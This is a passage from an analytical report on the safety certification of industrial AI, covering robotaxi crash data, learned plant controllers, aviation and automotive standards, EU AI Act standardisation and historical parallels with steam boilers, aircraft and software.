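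The 82 percent figure reflects the whole operation, in which the learned components work inside mapped areas, with weather limits, remote staff, and a company that owns every car and can restrict the entire fleet in a day. The statistics do not show how the same software would perform in a privately owned car in a snowstorm, and no city in the comparison has appreciable snow. They also cover only Waymo, the one operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Zoox. The IIHS president warned that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

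Within those limits, the people who wanted to build first have the stronger argument about robotaxis. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 841 crashes with injuries, which would have happened if it had waited for a theory of perception. Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

Accident records are less useful for judging other kinds of industrial AI than for judging self-driving vehicles, because a change in safety takes longer to detect when the existing system is already very safe. Human drivers injure people so often that a few million miles can be enough to show that a self-driving fleet is safer. Aircraft controls and chemical trip systems fail so rarely that a learned replacement could be a hundred times worse for years before anyone could tell from the accident record.

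### Learned controllers in plants

There are far fewer public records of learned controllers in plants, and most come from the companies that sell or use them. In the best-known case, the automation company Yokogawa and the plant's owner, JSR, let a controller trained by trial and error run part of a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days in early 2022. The controller adjusted valves that operators had set by hand, day and night, because conventional control had not managed them well. It had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within its quality limits while using as much waste heat as possible.

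Engineers trained the controller on a simulator and had plant staff check its decisions. It then ran the column through the existing control system, with the usual safety functions in place. The companies reported that all the product met its specification, through rain, snow and sudden changes of temperature. The plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in 2023 after about a year of use, and reported that it cut steam consumption by around 40 percent compared with manual control.

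Google's data centres are the other standard example. In 2016 its AI laboratory DeepMind built neural networks that recommended cooling settings to operators, and reported that they cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. Two years later Google let a successor system adjust the cooling directly. Every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how possible actions would change energy use, and picks the most efficient one that satisfies a list of safety constraints. It discards actions if its predictions about them are too uncertain. The local control system also checks each instruction before carrying it out, and operators can switch back to ordinary rule-based control at any time.

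Google reported that savings grew from about 12 percent to about 30 percent after some months, as the system gathered data. The savings would probably have been larger without the safety limits, which kept the controller in a narrower range than the equipment allowed. DeepMind researchers later tried a similar method in two commercial buildings and saved 9 and 13 percent. Those live experiments are the better guide to the savings that might be possible in an ordinary building.

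These controllers closely resemble the learned controller in the reactor example. They take numerical inputs, the physics is well understood, conditions change over minutes, and a conventional system can take over. The designers did not rely on the network for safety, so they needed neither a generalisation bound nor a proof about it. This suggests that engineers can build a useful class of industrial AI without the missing foundations, at least where a simple, independent backup is possible.

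The records provide very little evidence about failure rates, though. A run of 35 days is 840 hours, and by the 3/λ rule, a run of that length without a dangerous failure shows only that such failures are rarer than about one in 280 hours. Even ten such plants running for ten years without a dangerous failure would only just support a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. The companies also chose which projects to announce, and they had no reason to publicize a plant that switched off its learned controller after a month.

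### What surveys of firms measure

Surveys avoid some of that selection by including both firms that have succeeded with AI and firms that have not. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 13.5 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. Manufacturers were below average in 2024, at about one in ten.

Estimates of AI use by American firms depend heavily on the survey question. In 2025 about 10 percent of firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Late that year the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share rose to about 17 percent. Neither headline figure separates a chatbot that drafts letters from a controller that moves a valve, so neither is a good measure of AI in the control uses that worry Sifakis.

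The most informative study of American factories examines what happened after they adopted AI. Kristina McElheran, a management researcher at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues published it in 2025, using Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturing firms for 2017 and 2021. They looked for a productivity J-curve, in which output per unit of input first falls while a firm spends money and effort on reorganising, then rises above its starting point.

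One study found that firms that adopted AI were about 1.3 percentage points less productive in the short run. Over the longer run, early adopters outperformed comparable firms in productivity and market share, especially if they already had good digital systems. Older firms suffered the largest early losses. Nearly a third of those losses were associated with a decline in structured management practices, such as monitoring key performance indicators.

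Firms that expect to gain from AI are more likely to adopt it, so simple comparisons make its short-run effect look too favourable. When McElheran and her colleagues corrected for this, the estimated initial loss grew to about 60 percentage points. A loss that large would ruin most manufacturers, so the estimate probably applies to firms that the correction treats as pushed into AI, not to typical adopters. The evidence for an initial loss is more credible than the estimate of its size. The estimate of the long-run gain is biased upward, because it leaves out firms that closed after a failed project. The data also predate today's language models.

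The J-curve matters for how long industrial AI may take. If the dip in productivity comes from retraining staff and connecting old machines, better mathematics would not remove it. Firms' survey answers are consistent with this. Among EU businesses that had considered AI but did not use it, the most common reason they gave was a lack of relevant expertise.

Researchers who work with factories list more technical obstacles. Lee and colleagues name noisy and incomplete data, models whose reasoning engineers cannot follow, and physical laws that are hard to build into a trained model. They also find it difficult to connect a model to existing equipment, make it respond quickly enough, and repeat a success across many factories. Only some of these obstacles concern the foundations that the critics want. Explaining a model's decisions and predicting its performance on a new machine are research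 problems, while cleaning up sensor records mostly takes money and time.

Consultancies publish more dramatic numbers, which people often cite as if they were measurements. Gartner, for example, forecast in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of projects using AI agents by the end of 2027. Gartner sells advice on such projects, and its forecast mainly covers office software, where a company can abandon a project for reasons unrelated to safety, such as cost.

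Headline survey figures on AI use do not separate firms deterred by missing foundations from firms that had no use for AI. A manufacturer that never tried a learned controller, because its engineers could not see how to get one past a safety assessor, is counted only as a firm that does not use AI. This limitation matters here because, if missing foundations are holding industrial AI back, the effect would show in firms like this one.

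## Case reports from certification and standards projects

Some firms submit learned components to safety assessors, and since about 2019 regulators, standards committees and publicly funded programmes have been working out what the assessors should ask for. The records of this work include dates, drafts and lists of exclusions, which make it fairly easy to see where it got stuck. They are a poor guide to how long the work has to take, because most people who write standards have other full-time jobs, drafts spend months out for comment, and none of these projects had nearly the money or staff of a large AI company.

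### Aviation: the Daedalean studies and EASA's guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with a case small enough to study in detail, a camera system that the Swiss company Daedalean was developing to guide aircraft to the runway. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean examined whether neural networks could do such work in safety-critical avionics, and how far existing guidance applied. A second project took ten months and led to a 136-page report. EASA wanted it to cover topics the first had left out and to develop the idea of learning assurance, the planned steps that give an assessor confidence in a component that was trained rather than written line by line.

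The Daedalean studies turned the traditional V-shaped process into a W, with an extra descent and climb for the data and the training:

1. The team writes requirements for the learned component, including the runways, weather and approach angles it must handle.
2. It derives requirements for the data, collects and labels images, and checks that they represent those conditions.
3. It chooses a network and a training method, records the settings, and trains.
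4. It tests the trained network on images that played no part in training. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. It converts the network into a program for the aircraft's computer and repeats the tests, because the conversion often rounds the weights and can change the output.
6. It checks the finished component against the requirements, and a separate reviewer checks the data and training steps.

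This restores much of the traceability lost in training, but it does not establish how many images or what test score would be enough.

EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* records that the agency used findings from both studies in the draft guidance it released for comment in April 2021. The first final version followed in December 2021 and covered only AI that assists people. The second, in March 2024, added AI that makes decisions under human oversight. EASA (2026) proposed a third in June, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), systems based on explicit rules, and operations with no person present. Comments closed in August.

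None of this is binding. EASA describes the 283-page 2024 issue as something applicants can use until rules exist, not as definitive or detailed guidance. The agency published its first proposed rules in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation.

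The guidance explains fairly well what an applicant should show, but EASA left part of how to show it open until research projects had reported. One of these, Machine Learning Application Approval, studied how to demonstrate that a model generalises, that its data are complete and representative, and that it is robust. Learning theorists have not found useful bounds that answer the same questions. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed as one difficulty that requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves.

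According to the 2024 issue, aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards systems built on explicit knowledge. Because these companies want approval, their choice gives some support to Sifakis's view that learning needs to be combined with rules. The second Daedalean project examined whether the graphics processors that run most neural networks could comply with aviation's guidance on electronic hardware and multicore processors. It identified problems that take up an appendix, which EASA withheld from the first published version of the report.

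### The aircraft standard and what it excludes

SAE International, a US engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation electronics in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its main task is to write the standard that manufacturers would follow, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

The committee first examined why the existing standards don't fit AI, and published its answer in April 2021 as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a 61-page statement of concerns. According to a later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), critics say the standards don't fit because engineers cannot directly trace what a network has learned back to the functions it serves.

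The draft standard treats the network and the processing of its data as a single unit, the "machine learning constituent". Engineers follow the usual aviation process for the rest of the system, but for this unit they also meet extra objectives for data and learning, which are stricter when the consequences of failure are worse.

The draft covers only some learned systems:

- The network must have learned offline from labelled examples. Reinforcement learning has to wait for a later edition.
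- The network may not go on learning in service. The committee treats a deployed network as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or not.
- The component may not rank above level C on aviation's five-step scale of development assurance, on which A is the strictest. Level C is for failures that reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload without putting the aircraft in grave danger.

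Cybersecurity and human factors are also out of scope, and the committee is writing separate reports on them.

These limits exclude much of this field's work. The distillation column controller in Japan learned by trial and error, so a similar controller for an aircraft would fall outside the standard. The drone networks that Reluplex checked learned from a table of correct answers, which the standard allows, but airliners' collision-avoidance software normally has to meet level B.

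Aviation regulators accept failures of the severity covered by level C up to about once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). That rate is 1,000 times Sifakis's limit and 10,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures. The committee explains the restriction as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. The restriction also falls close to the point where testing stops being practical, because a fleet in service can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁵ but not 10⁻⁹.

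The standard is late. EUROCAE had aimed to publish it by the end of 2025. The first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and by August, when EUROCAE opened the draft to public comment, the target had moved to June 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027, so a standard that covers it is probably some years away.

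### Road vehicles and factory equipment

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already had two safety standards for car makers. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 after about three years of work, extends both to AI. It describes a life cycle for training data, ways of deriving safety requirements for a learned component, and the safety argument that a maker should build from the evidence. ISO uses a publicly available specification (PAS) to publish something before there is enough agreement for a full standard, and has to confirm, replace or withdraw it within a few years.

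ISO/PAS 8800 gives no figure for how often a camera may miss a pedestrian. Each manufacturer derives its own target and defends it to an assessor. Car safety standards have always left much of the analysis to the manufacturer, but assessors broadly accept a well-run process as evidence that ordinary software is safe, and they have no comparable experience with trained networks.

Factories started from a more restrictive standard. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against using it at SIL 2 and above. In January 2024 the international committees for AI and for functional safety published a more useful joint technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which classifies AI by its use and by whether existing standards can cover the technology. The AI may carry out a safety function, help engineers develop one, affect safety only indirectly,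 or be separated well enough that it cannot affect safety. Existing standards may cover the technology fully, cover it with extra measures, or be unable to cover it.

Under these categories, the reactor is a fairly easy case. If the trip system shares nothing with the learned controller, the controller performs no safety function, and the assessor can concentrate on whether the two are really separate. A robot that stops when a neural network detects a person is a hard case, because the network performs the safety function. TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. The committees took up the requirements in a separate project, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

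### Research programmes in Germany and France

KI-Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI") was the German car industry's attempt to work through one example, a neural network that detects pedestrians in city traffic. Volkswagen led the project, which ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with a budget of about €41 million. The partners generated artificial street scenes in which they could control every detail, collected methods for finding and reducing the network's weaknesses, and tried to connect the results in a safety argument. They finished on schedule and published much of the work in an open-access book. The project produced methods but no detector that an authority had approved. Siemens then led a related project, safe.trAIn, on driverless regional trains.

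France's Confiance.ai, a broader project, brought together companies including Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo with public research institutes from 2021 to 2024, on a budget of about €45 million. It produced a method covering the whole development of a trustworthy AI component and a public catalogue of software tools. Some of the partners have since formed a European association to keep the results in use. As with the German project, the public results are mostly tools and procedures, and it is hard to tell from them how much easier it became to certify any particular product.

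SafeTRANS, a German research network for transport safety, wanted something more permanent. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) proposes a joint German research centre in which companies would supply the applications and set priorities, and academics would work on the foundations. Its industrial contributors came from Bosch, SAP, Siemens, Trumpf, Volkswagen and ZF. The roadmap sorts the research into eight groups of about five to ten challenges each, among them these:

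| Group | One of the questions in it |
|---|---|
| Operational design domains | Does the data contain everything in the surroundings that matters for the task? |
| Safety by design | How can a network reliably flag inputs unlike those it was trained on? |
| Verification and validation | How do guarantees about components combine into a guarantee about the system? |
| Explanation | What explanation can a person understand in the time available? |
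| Human interaction | When does an operator know enough to take back control? |
| Cooperation | What can a group safely do when a rare event ruins its plan? |
| Stability | Will a control loop that contains a network settle down or oscillate? |

A database that labels people only as "pedestrian" may lead a car to expect a child chasing a ball to stop at the kerb. A function for driving through roundabouts might rely on other drivers keeping to their lanes, and would have to switch off in a city like Rome, where they don't. Some in industry had concluded that current techniques could not safely hand control back to a driver who has stopped paying attention. The driver needs so long to catch up that the maker might as well build a car that needs no driver.

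Researchers have studied robustness, uncertainty and the detection of unfamiliar inputs separately, but hardly anyone has studied how to guarantee all three at once, as a certified product would require.

The roadmap cites the car industry's "broad retreat from highly autonomous driving" as a sign of what happens without the foundations, but Waymo has since expanded, so that account is incomplete. The roadmap's own history shows how slowly such plans can move. SafeTRANS's contributors submitted it to the research ministry in December 2021. SafeTRANS published it with slight changes in December 2023, and in that version the centre was still a plan.

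### The standards behind the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI used in critical infrastructure and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The requirements are general, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers.

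In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They then missed an extended deadline of August 2025. In autumn 2025, as emergency measures, they postponed new proposals unrelated to the AI Act and asked the responsible committee to set up small drafting groups, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They also allowed drafts to skip the final vote if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version, so a first edition may appear with faults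 that reviewers have already pointed out.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for a company's governance, documentation and control of the AI life cycle. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other high-risk standards were still in development that month. Work on the one for risk management, which matters more to safety engineers, began in April 2024 and had produced a public draft by June 2026. *AI Risk Management*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, notes that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but that the standard does not specify the acceptable levels.

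The European Union's amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for moving the law's dates.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

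Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates will not move if the standards are late again. Systems on the market before the relevant date can stay there, and makers can keep selling units of the same model, until the design changes significantly. This exemption could matter more than the dates to factories, which keep equipment for decades. But manufacturers will have to work out whether retraining a network counts as a significant change.

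### What the dates can tell

| Project | Began | Delivered | Time taken | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA–Daedalean studies | First study 2020 | Two reports | Ten months for the second | How much evidence is enough |
| EASA guidance | Draft in April 2021 | Issues in 2021 and 2024, third proposed in 2026 | Over five years so far | Binding rules, some methods of proof |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | 2019 | Statement of concerns (2021), taxonomy (2024), draft standard | Seven years so far | Reinforcement learning, learning in service, levels A and B |
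| ISO/PAS 8800 | About 2021 | Published December 2024 | About three years | Numerical targets |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | About 2020 | Published January 2024 | About four years | Requirements to certify against |
| KI-Absicherung | July 2019 | Methods, artificial data, example safety argument | Three years | An approved detector |
| Confiance.ai | 2021 | Method and tool catalogue | Four years | Effect on certification |
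| SafeTRANS roadmap | Submitted December 2021 | Published December 2023 | Two years to publication | The research centre, still a plan in 2023 |
| AI Act standards | May 2023 | One, with legal effect from October 2026 | Nearly three and a half years for the first | The remaining high-risk standards |

The average of the fourth column would not be a sound estimate of the time needed to certify industrial AI, because research programmes finish when their funding ends, whether or not they have solved the problem. The AI Act standards were also late partly for non-scientific reasons. The Commission requested them 14 months before the Act was published, so the committee spent its first year drafting against a text that could still change. The measures meant to speed up the committee's work concerned votes and working groups.

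The last column is better evidence, because the gaps are similar in different industries. Committees have agreed on procedures, such as how to document data, who reviews it, and when to test again. They have mostly not agreed on how much evidence would justify claiming a low failure rate for a trained network, and have left that to the applicant or restricted the scope so that the question does not arise. The first finished AI Act standard covers how a company organises its work, which depends least on the underlying science. This fits the critics' view that something is missing, but it doesn't show that only a general theory could supply it. A few completed certifications that other applicants could copy might settle many of the same questions.

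### Industry's case for lighter rules

Manufacturers also used the delay to object that a machine containing AI would have to satisfy both the AI Act and existing product safety law. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, said it wanted a single compliance route, not deregulation. Its proposal would keep all the high-risk obligations but impose them through product safety laws.

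At the Hannover industrial fair in April 2026, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised to push for freeing industrial AI from what he called an "overly restrictive straitjacket", according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026). Daily Maverick (2026) quotes him as wanting to exempt it "where possible". Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, thought the Commission's proposed relief was too limited to make much difference. The German machinery makers' association, VDMA, said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a halfway compromise that added confusion.

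Trade unions strongly objected to moving machinery out of the Act's main regime. industriAll Europe, which represents industrial workers, argued that the move would exempt AI safety components exactly where they protect people at work, and asked for evidence that the existing arrangement placed a disproportionate burden on manufacturers. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* adds that AI now does jobs that mechanical guards used to do, so a failure can kill. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that machinery law deals with physical safety and was not designed for the full range of AI risks, such as the effect of AI on the pace of work.

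The manufacturers got much of what they wanted on machinery. Parliament approved the amended law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026). Machinery now falls under its own regulation, and the Commission must add requirements to it that match the AI Act's and apply by 2 August 2028. The law also clarifies that AI which only optimises performance or adds convenience does not perform a safety function. Optimising performance would not by itself exempt a learned reactor controller, because a part whose malfunction endangers people still counts as a safety component.

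DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving from the change at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized firm, though DIGITALEUROPE lobbied for the change. The unions' fear of a permanent exemption looks overstated now that the law obliges the Commission to carry the requirements over, but their concern about a gap is reasonable. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, notes that the new machinery rules take effect on 20 January 2027 and that no harmonised machinery standard on AI exists yet. Until the Commission acts, which could take another year and a half, the maker of a robot that uses a neural network to detect people will have to meet general safety requirements with no agreed method for showing that the network is good enough.

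## Historical comparison: how long earlier engineering foundations took

Steam boilers, aircraft and software all went on sale before anyone had agreed how to judge their safety, as robots that use neural networks have now. The wait for a usable theory ranged from about five years to more than a century. With steam, the theory of how the engine worked was little help in preventing deaths from boilers.

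### From craft to engineering

Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 1990 that engineering disciplines usually develop in three stages. An earlier book from the National Academies prints her summary:

| | Craft | Commercial practice | Professional engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Virtuosos and amateurs | Skilled craftsmen | Educated professionals |
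| How they work | Intuition and brute force | Established procedure | Analysis and theory |
| How they improve | Haphazard repetition | Pragmatic refinement | Science |
| How knowledge spreads | Casually and unreliably | Training in mechanics | Professional education |

In this model, commerce usually comes before science and often prompts it, because firms run into problems their procedures cannot solve. Shaw illustrates the stages with bridges in *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*. Roman builders learned from collapses and used no deliberate mathematics to choose sizes or shapes, yet their methods lasted until the nineteenth century. One fifteenth-century rule set a pier's thickness at a quarter of the bridge's height.

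People trusted stone bridges for many centuries without a theory that guaranteed they would not collapse. Builders followed rules that worked because stone arches changed little and builders used plenty of stone. In *A.M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Joseph Sifakis* (Calude, 2019), Sifakis instead says that people trust a bridge because such a theory exists.

Experience with stone was a poor guide to building with iron, just as the reactor controller's record with one catalyst is a poor guide to its performance with the next. Builders put up the first major iron bridge at Coalbrookdale, England, in 1779. In 1847, a cast-iron railway bridge over the River Dee collapsed under a train, killing five people. Shaw dates the formal analysis of a whole bridge structure to about 1850, about 70 years after Coalbrookdale.

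### Steam engines and exploding boilers

Thomas Newcomen's engine began pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824, 112 years later, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson developed it into a usable theory around 1850. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the laws of thermodynamics came out of a long and confusing period of experiments with engines.

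Carnot's theory gives the maximum work an engine can get from heat, but it doesn't explain why boilers burst. Leveson notes in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that engineers quickly learned about thermodynamics and the action of steam in the cylinder but understood little about corrosion or the build-up of pressure in the boiler, so their safety devices failed. She concludes that whenever technology has run ahead of science, there have been more accidents until science caught up.

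Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries are a good test of that claim, because Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, reconstructed the traffic as well as the explosions. Their yearly figures give these totals:

| Period | Boiler explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
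| 1825–1829 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 |
| 1830–1847 | 155 | 1,507 | 14 | 131 |
| 1848–1852 | 69 | 899 | 8 | 106 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 2 | 28 |

The explosion rate fell by almost four-fifths between the first period and 1848–1852, before there was any effective law. Boilermakers and mechanics achieved much of this through small improvements. One was a separate pump to feed water to the boiler, which boat owners widely adopted around 1850. Earlier pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, so most explosions happened at or near docks. The separate pump kept working.

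So Leveson's "always" is too strong if it refers to the risk of a single journey. Her claim holds up better for the public as a whole, because yearly deaths rose tenfold between those two periods. Each mile had become safer, but yearly traffic had grown about 19-fold. The victims were passengers and crew, and few passengers could have judged whether a boiler was safe. Passengers may still have been better off than on the alternatives, since Langlois and colleagues think stagecoaches were probably considerably more dangerous.

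Congress passed two laws on steamboat boilers. The 1838 law required inspections but gave inspectors no criteria, and paid them only through a $5 fee from the boat's owner. Langlois and colleagues found no effect on safety. The 1852 law limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required inspectors to test every boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It also required a safety valve in a locked case and licences for engineers. Estimates suggest that about 130 boilers would have exploded between 1853 and 1860 without the 1852 law, compared with the 47 that did. New pumps and better gauges, which spread in the same years, may account for some of the difference.

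An inspector could carry out the pressure test without knowing any thermodynamics. Congress needed a way to check boilers and a rough idea of why they fail, and it had lacked both. In 1824 some members of the House discussed barring high-pressure engines from steamboats, but the resolution died with almost no information available about engines or boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A ban might have had the wrong target, since low-pressure boilers had injured more people up to 1832, as Langlois and colleagues note.

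The missing knowledge came from experiments funded by what historians consider the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested boilers and blew some up in a quarry. They disproved the popular belief that water inside an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. They also showed that a boiler can burst without any sudden rise in pressure. The Institute printed only 500 copies of the report, and few people on the rivers read it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new study with long extracts from the report. The research took five years, and the findings took another thirteen to reach the people who ran boilers.

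Better science was not always accepted, either. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the failure of Evans's safety guard, a science-based device that the Treasury Department introduced under the 1852 law and that working engineers resisted.

Binding rules for boilers on land took much longer. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state wrote boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first national code in 1915, about two centuries after Newcomen's steam engine.

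### Aircraft and software

Theory arrived much faster in aviation. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 after testing about 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel they built. The first scheduled passenger airline opened in Florida in 1914, and by 1919 Ludwig Prandtl had published a theory that let designers calculate a wing's lift and drag. The US government began certifying aircraft types in 1927. The early victims were mostly pilots, who knew the risk, and more than thirty of them died flying the US government's airmail between 1918 and 1927.

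New kinds of accident still occurred after aviation had a theory of wings and a certification system. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in passenger service, broke up in the air and killed 56 people. Investigators pumped water in and out of a complete fuselage until it burst, and established that repeated pressurising of the cabin had cracked the metal. US rules did not require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" until 1970. Safety kept improving for decades afterwards, and the National Academies committee puts the risk of a fatal jet accident in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights.

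Businesses began to depend on software before it was called an engineering discipline. Companies started running business programs on computers in 1951, and a NATO conference popularised the term "software engineering" in 1968. Shaw (2002), in *Prospects for an Engineering Discipline of Software*, calls the term "a statement of aspiration". At the time, software worked well in many areas but arrived late, ran over budget and was unsuitable for life-critical uses.

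Tony Hoare published rules for proving programs correct in 1969. Aviation's first software standard, DO-178, came out in 1982 and relied on disciplined development, reviews and tests. The standard had no detailed guidance on using proofs in place of some tests until 2011, 42 years after Hoare's rules. In the meantime, regulators approved a great deal of flight software without proofs, and that software has a very good accident record.

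That record may owe as much to caution as to the standard. Leveson (1994), in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, attributed the small number of computer-related accidents to engineers' restraint in putting computers in charge of dangerous equipment. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, was an exception. Its makers relied on software where earlier models had hardware interlocks, and in the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses. Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that engineers still often replaced hardware backups with software. In the reactor example, this would mean removing the separate trip because the learned controller had behaved well for a few years.

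Software engineers also never found the single foundation that some of them wanted. In *Splitting the Difference*, Shapiro (1997) reviewed 25 years of professional journals and found repeated searches for one best solution, though software is too complex and varied for any single approach. As late as 2015, Shaw gave a talk asking whether software was engineering yet (InfoQ, *Software*, 2015).

### Model checking, where the theory came first

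Sifakis's own field developed in the opposite order, with theory coming before practical use. He presented the theory of model checking in his 1979 thesis, and Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson independently published their version in 1981. Sifakis told Calude that members of his jury found the mathematics attractive but doubted that anyone could apply it, because real systems can have an enormous number of states. His team's first tool could handle only 20,000 states, fewer than the 32,768 possible in a circuit with 15 on-off signals.

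He looked for systems small enough to check and found them in communication protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. The first encouraging applications came in the mid-1980s. Other researchers then found ways to represent huge sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing every state, and by 1990 they could check systems with more than 10²⁰ states. Sifakis founded Verimag in 1993, with industrial partners that wanted guarantees for software in aircraft and nuclear plants.

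In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong because a few entries were missing from a lookup table. Intel took a $475 million charge to replace chips and expanded its use of formal methods. In 2009 its engineers reported that they had largely replaced conventional testing with formal proof for the arithmetic core of a new processor.

The theory was at least 13 years old when the Pentium flaw, which injured nobody but was expensive for Intel, gave the company a strong reason to use it. Routine use in chip design took about two decades. This fits a 1985 study by Samuel Redwine and William Riddle, cited by Shaw, which found that software technologies take 15 to 20 years to go from basic research to wide use.

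This success met only part of engineers' needs. In the mid-1990s Sifakis decided that verification after the fact was "somehow hopeless" for complex systems, and moved to methods for designing them correctly from the start. His work on critical systems convinced him that engineers rarely build a complex system from scratch, and that they instead modify one that works and may keep its basic architecture for decades.

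| Case | From commercial use to theory | From theory to standard | Who bore the accidents or losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 112 years (Newcomen 1712, Carnot 1824) | 28 years to the 1852 steamboat law, 91 to the national boiler code | Passengers, crews, factory workers |
| Aircraft | About 5 years (first airline 1914, Prandtl's wing theory by 1919) | About 8 years to US certification | Mostly pilots at first, then passengers |
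| Software | 18 years (business programs 1951, Hoare 1969) | 13 years to DO-178, 42 until it had guidance on proofs | Users, including patients |
| Model checking | Theory came first, about 20 years before routine use | About 30 years until the aviation standard covered it | Chip makers, financially |

### The argument over alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, argued that machine learning had become alchemy while accepting an award at NIPS, the field's main conference. MindBlog's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018) reports his complaint that researchers don't know why some algorithms work and others don't, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing between designs. Rahimi granted that alchemists had made useful discoveries, but he thought alchemy was good enough only for uses like photo-sharing, not for health care.

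Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. His *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* argues that inventions have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and lists the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. He says theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He adds that researchers neglected neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked well in practice, partly because no theory guaranteed that training would succeed.

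LeCun is right about thermodynamics, but whether some of his other examples hold depends on which theory one counts. Radio came before information theory but after Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who works on AI ethics, went further and told VentureBeat that the engineers behind such earlier technologies, unlike those building large language models, had built on natural science they already understood. The boiler experiments count against his claim, since steamboat engineers had wrong ideas about why their boilers exploded.

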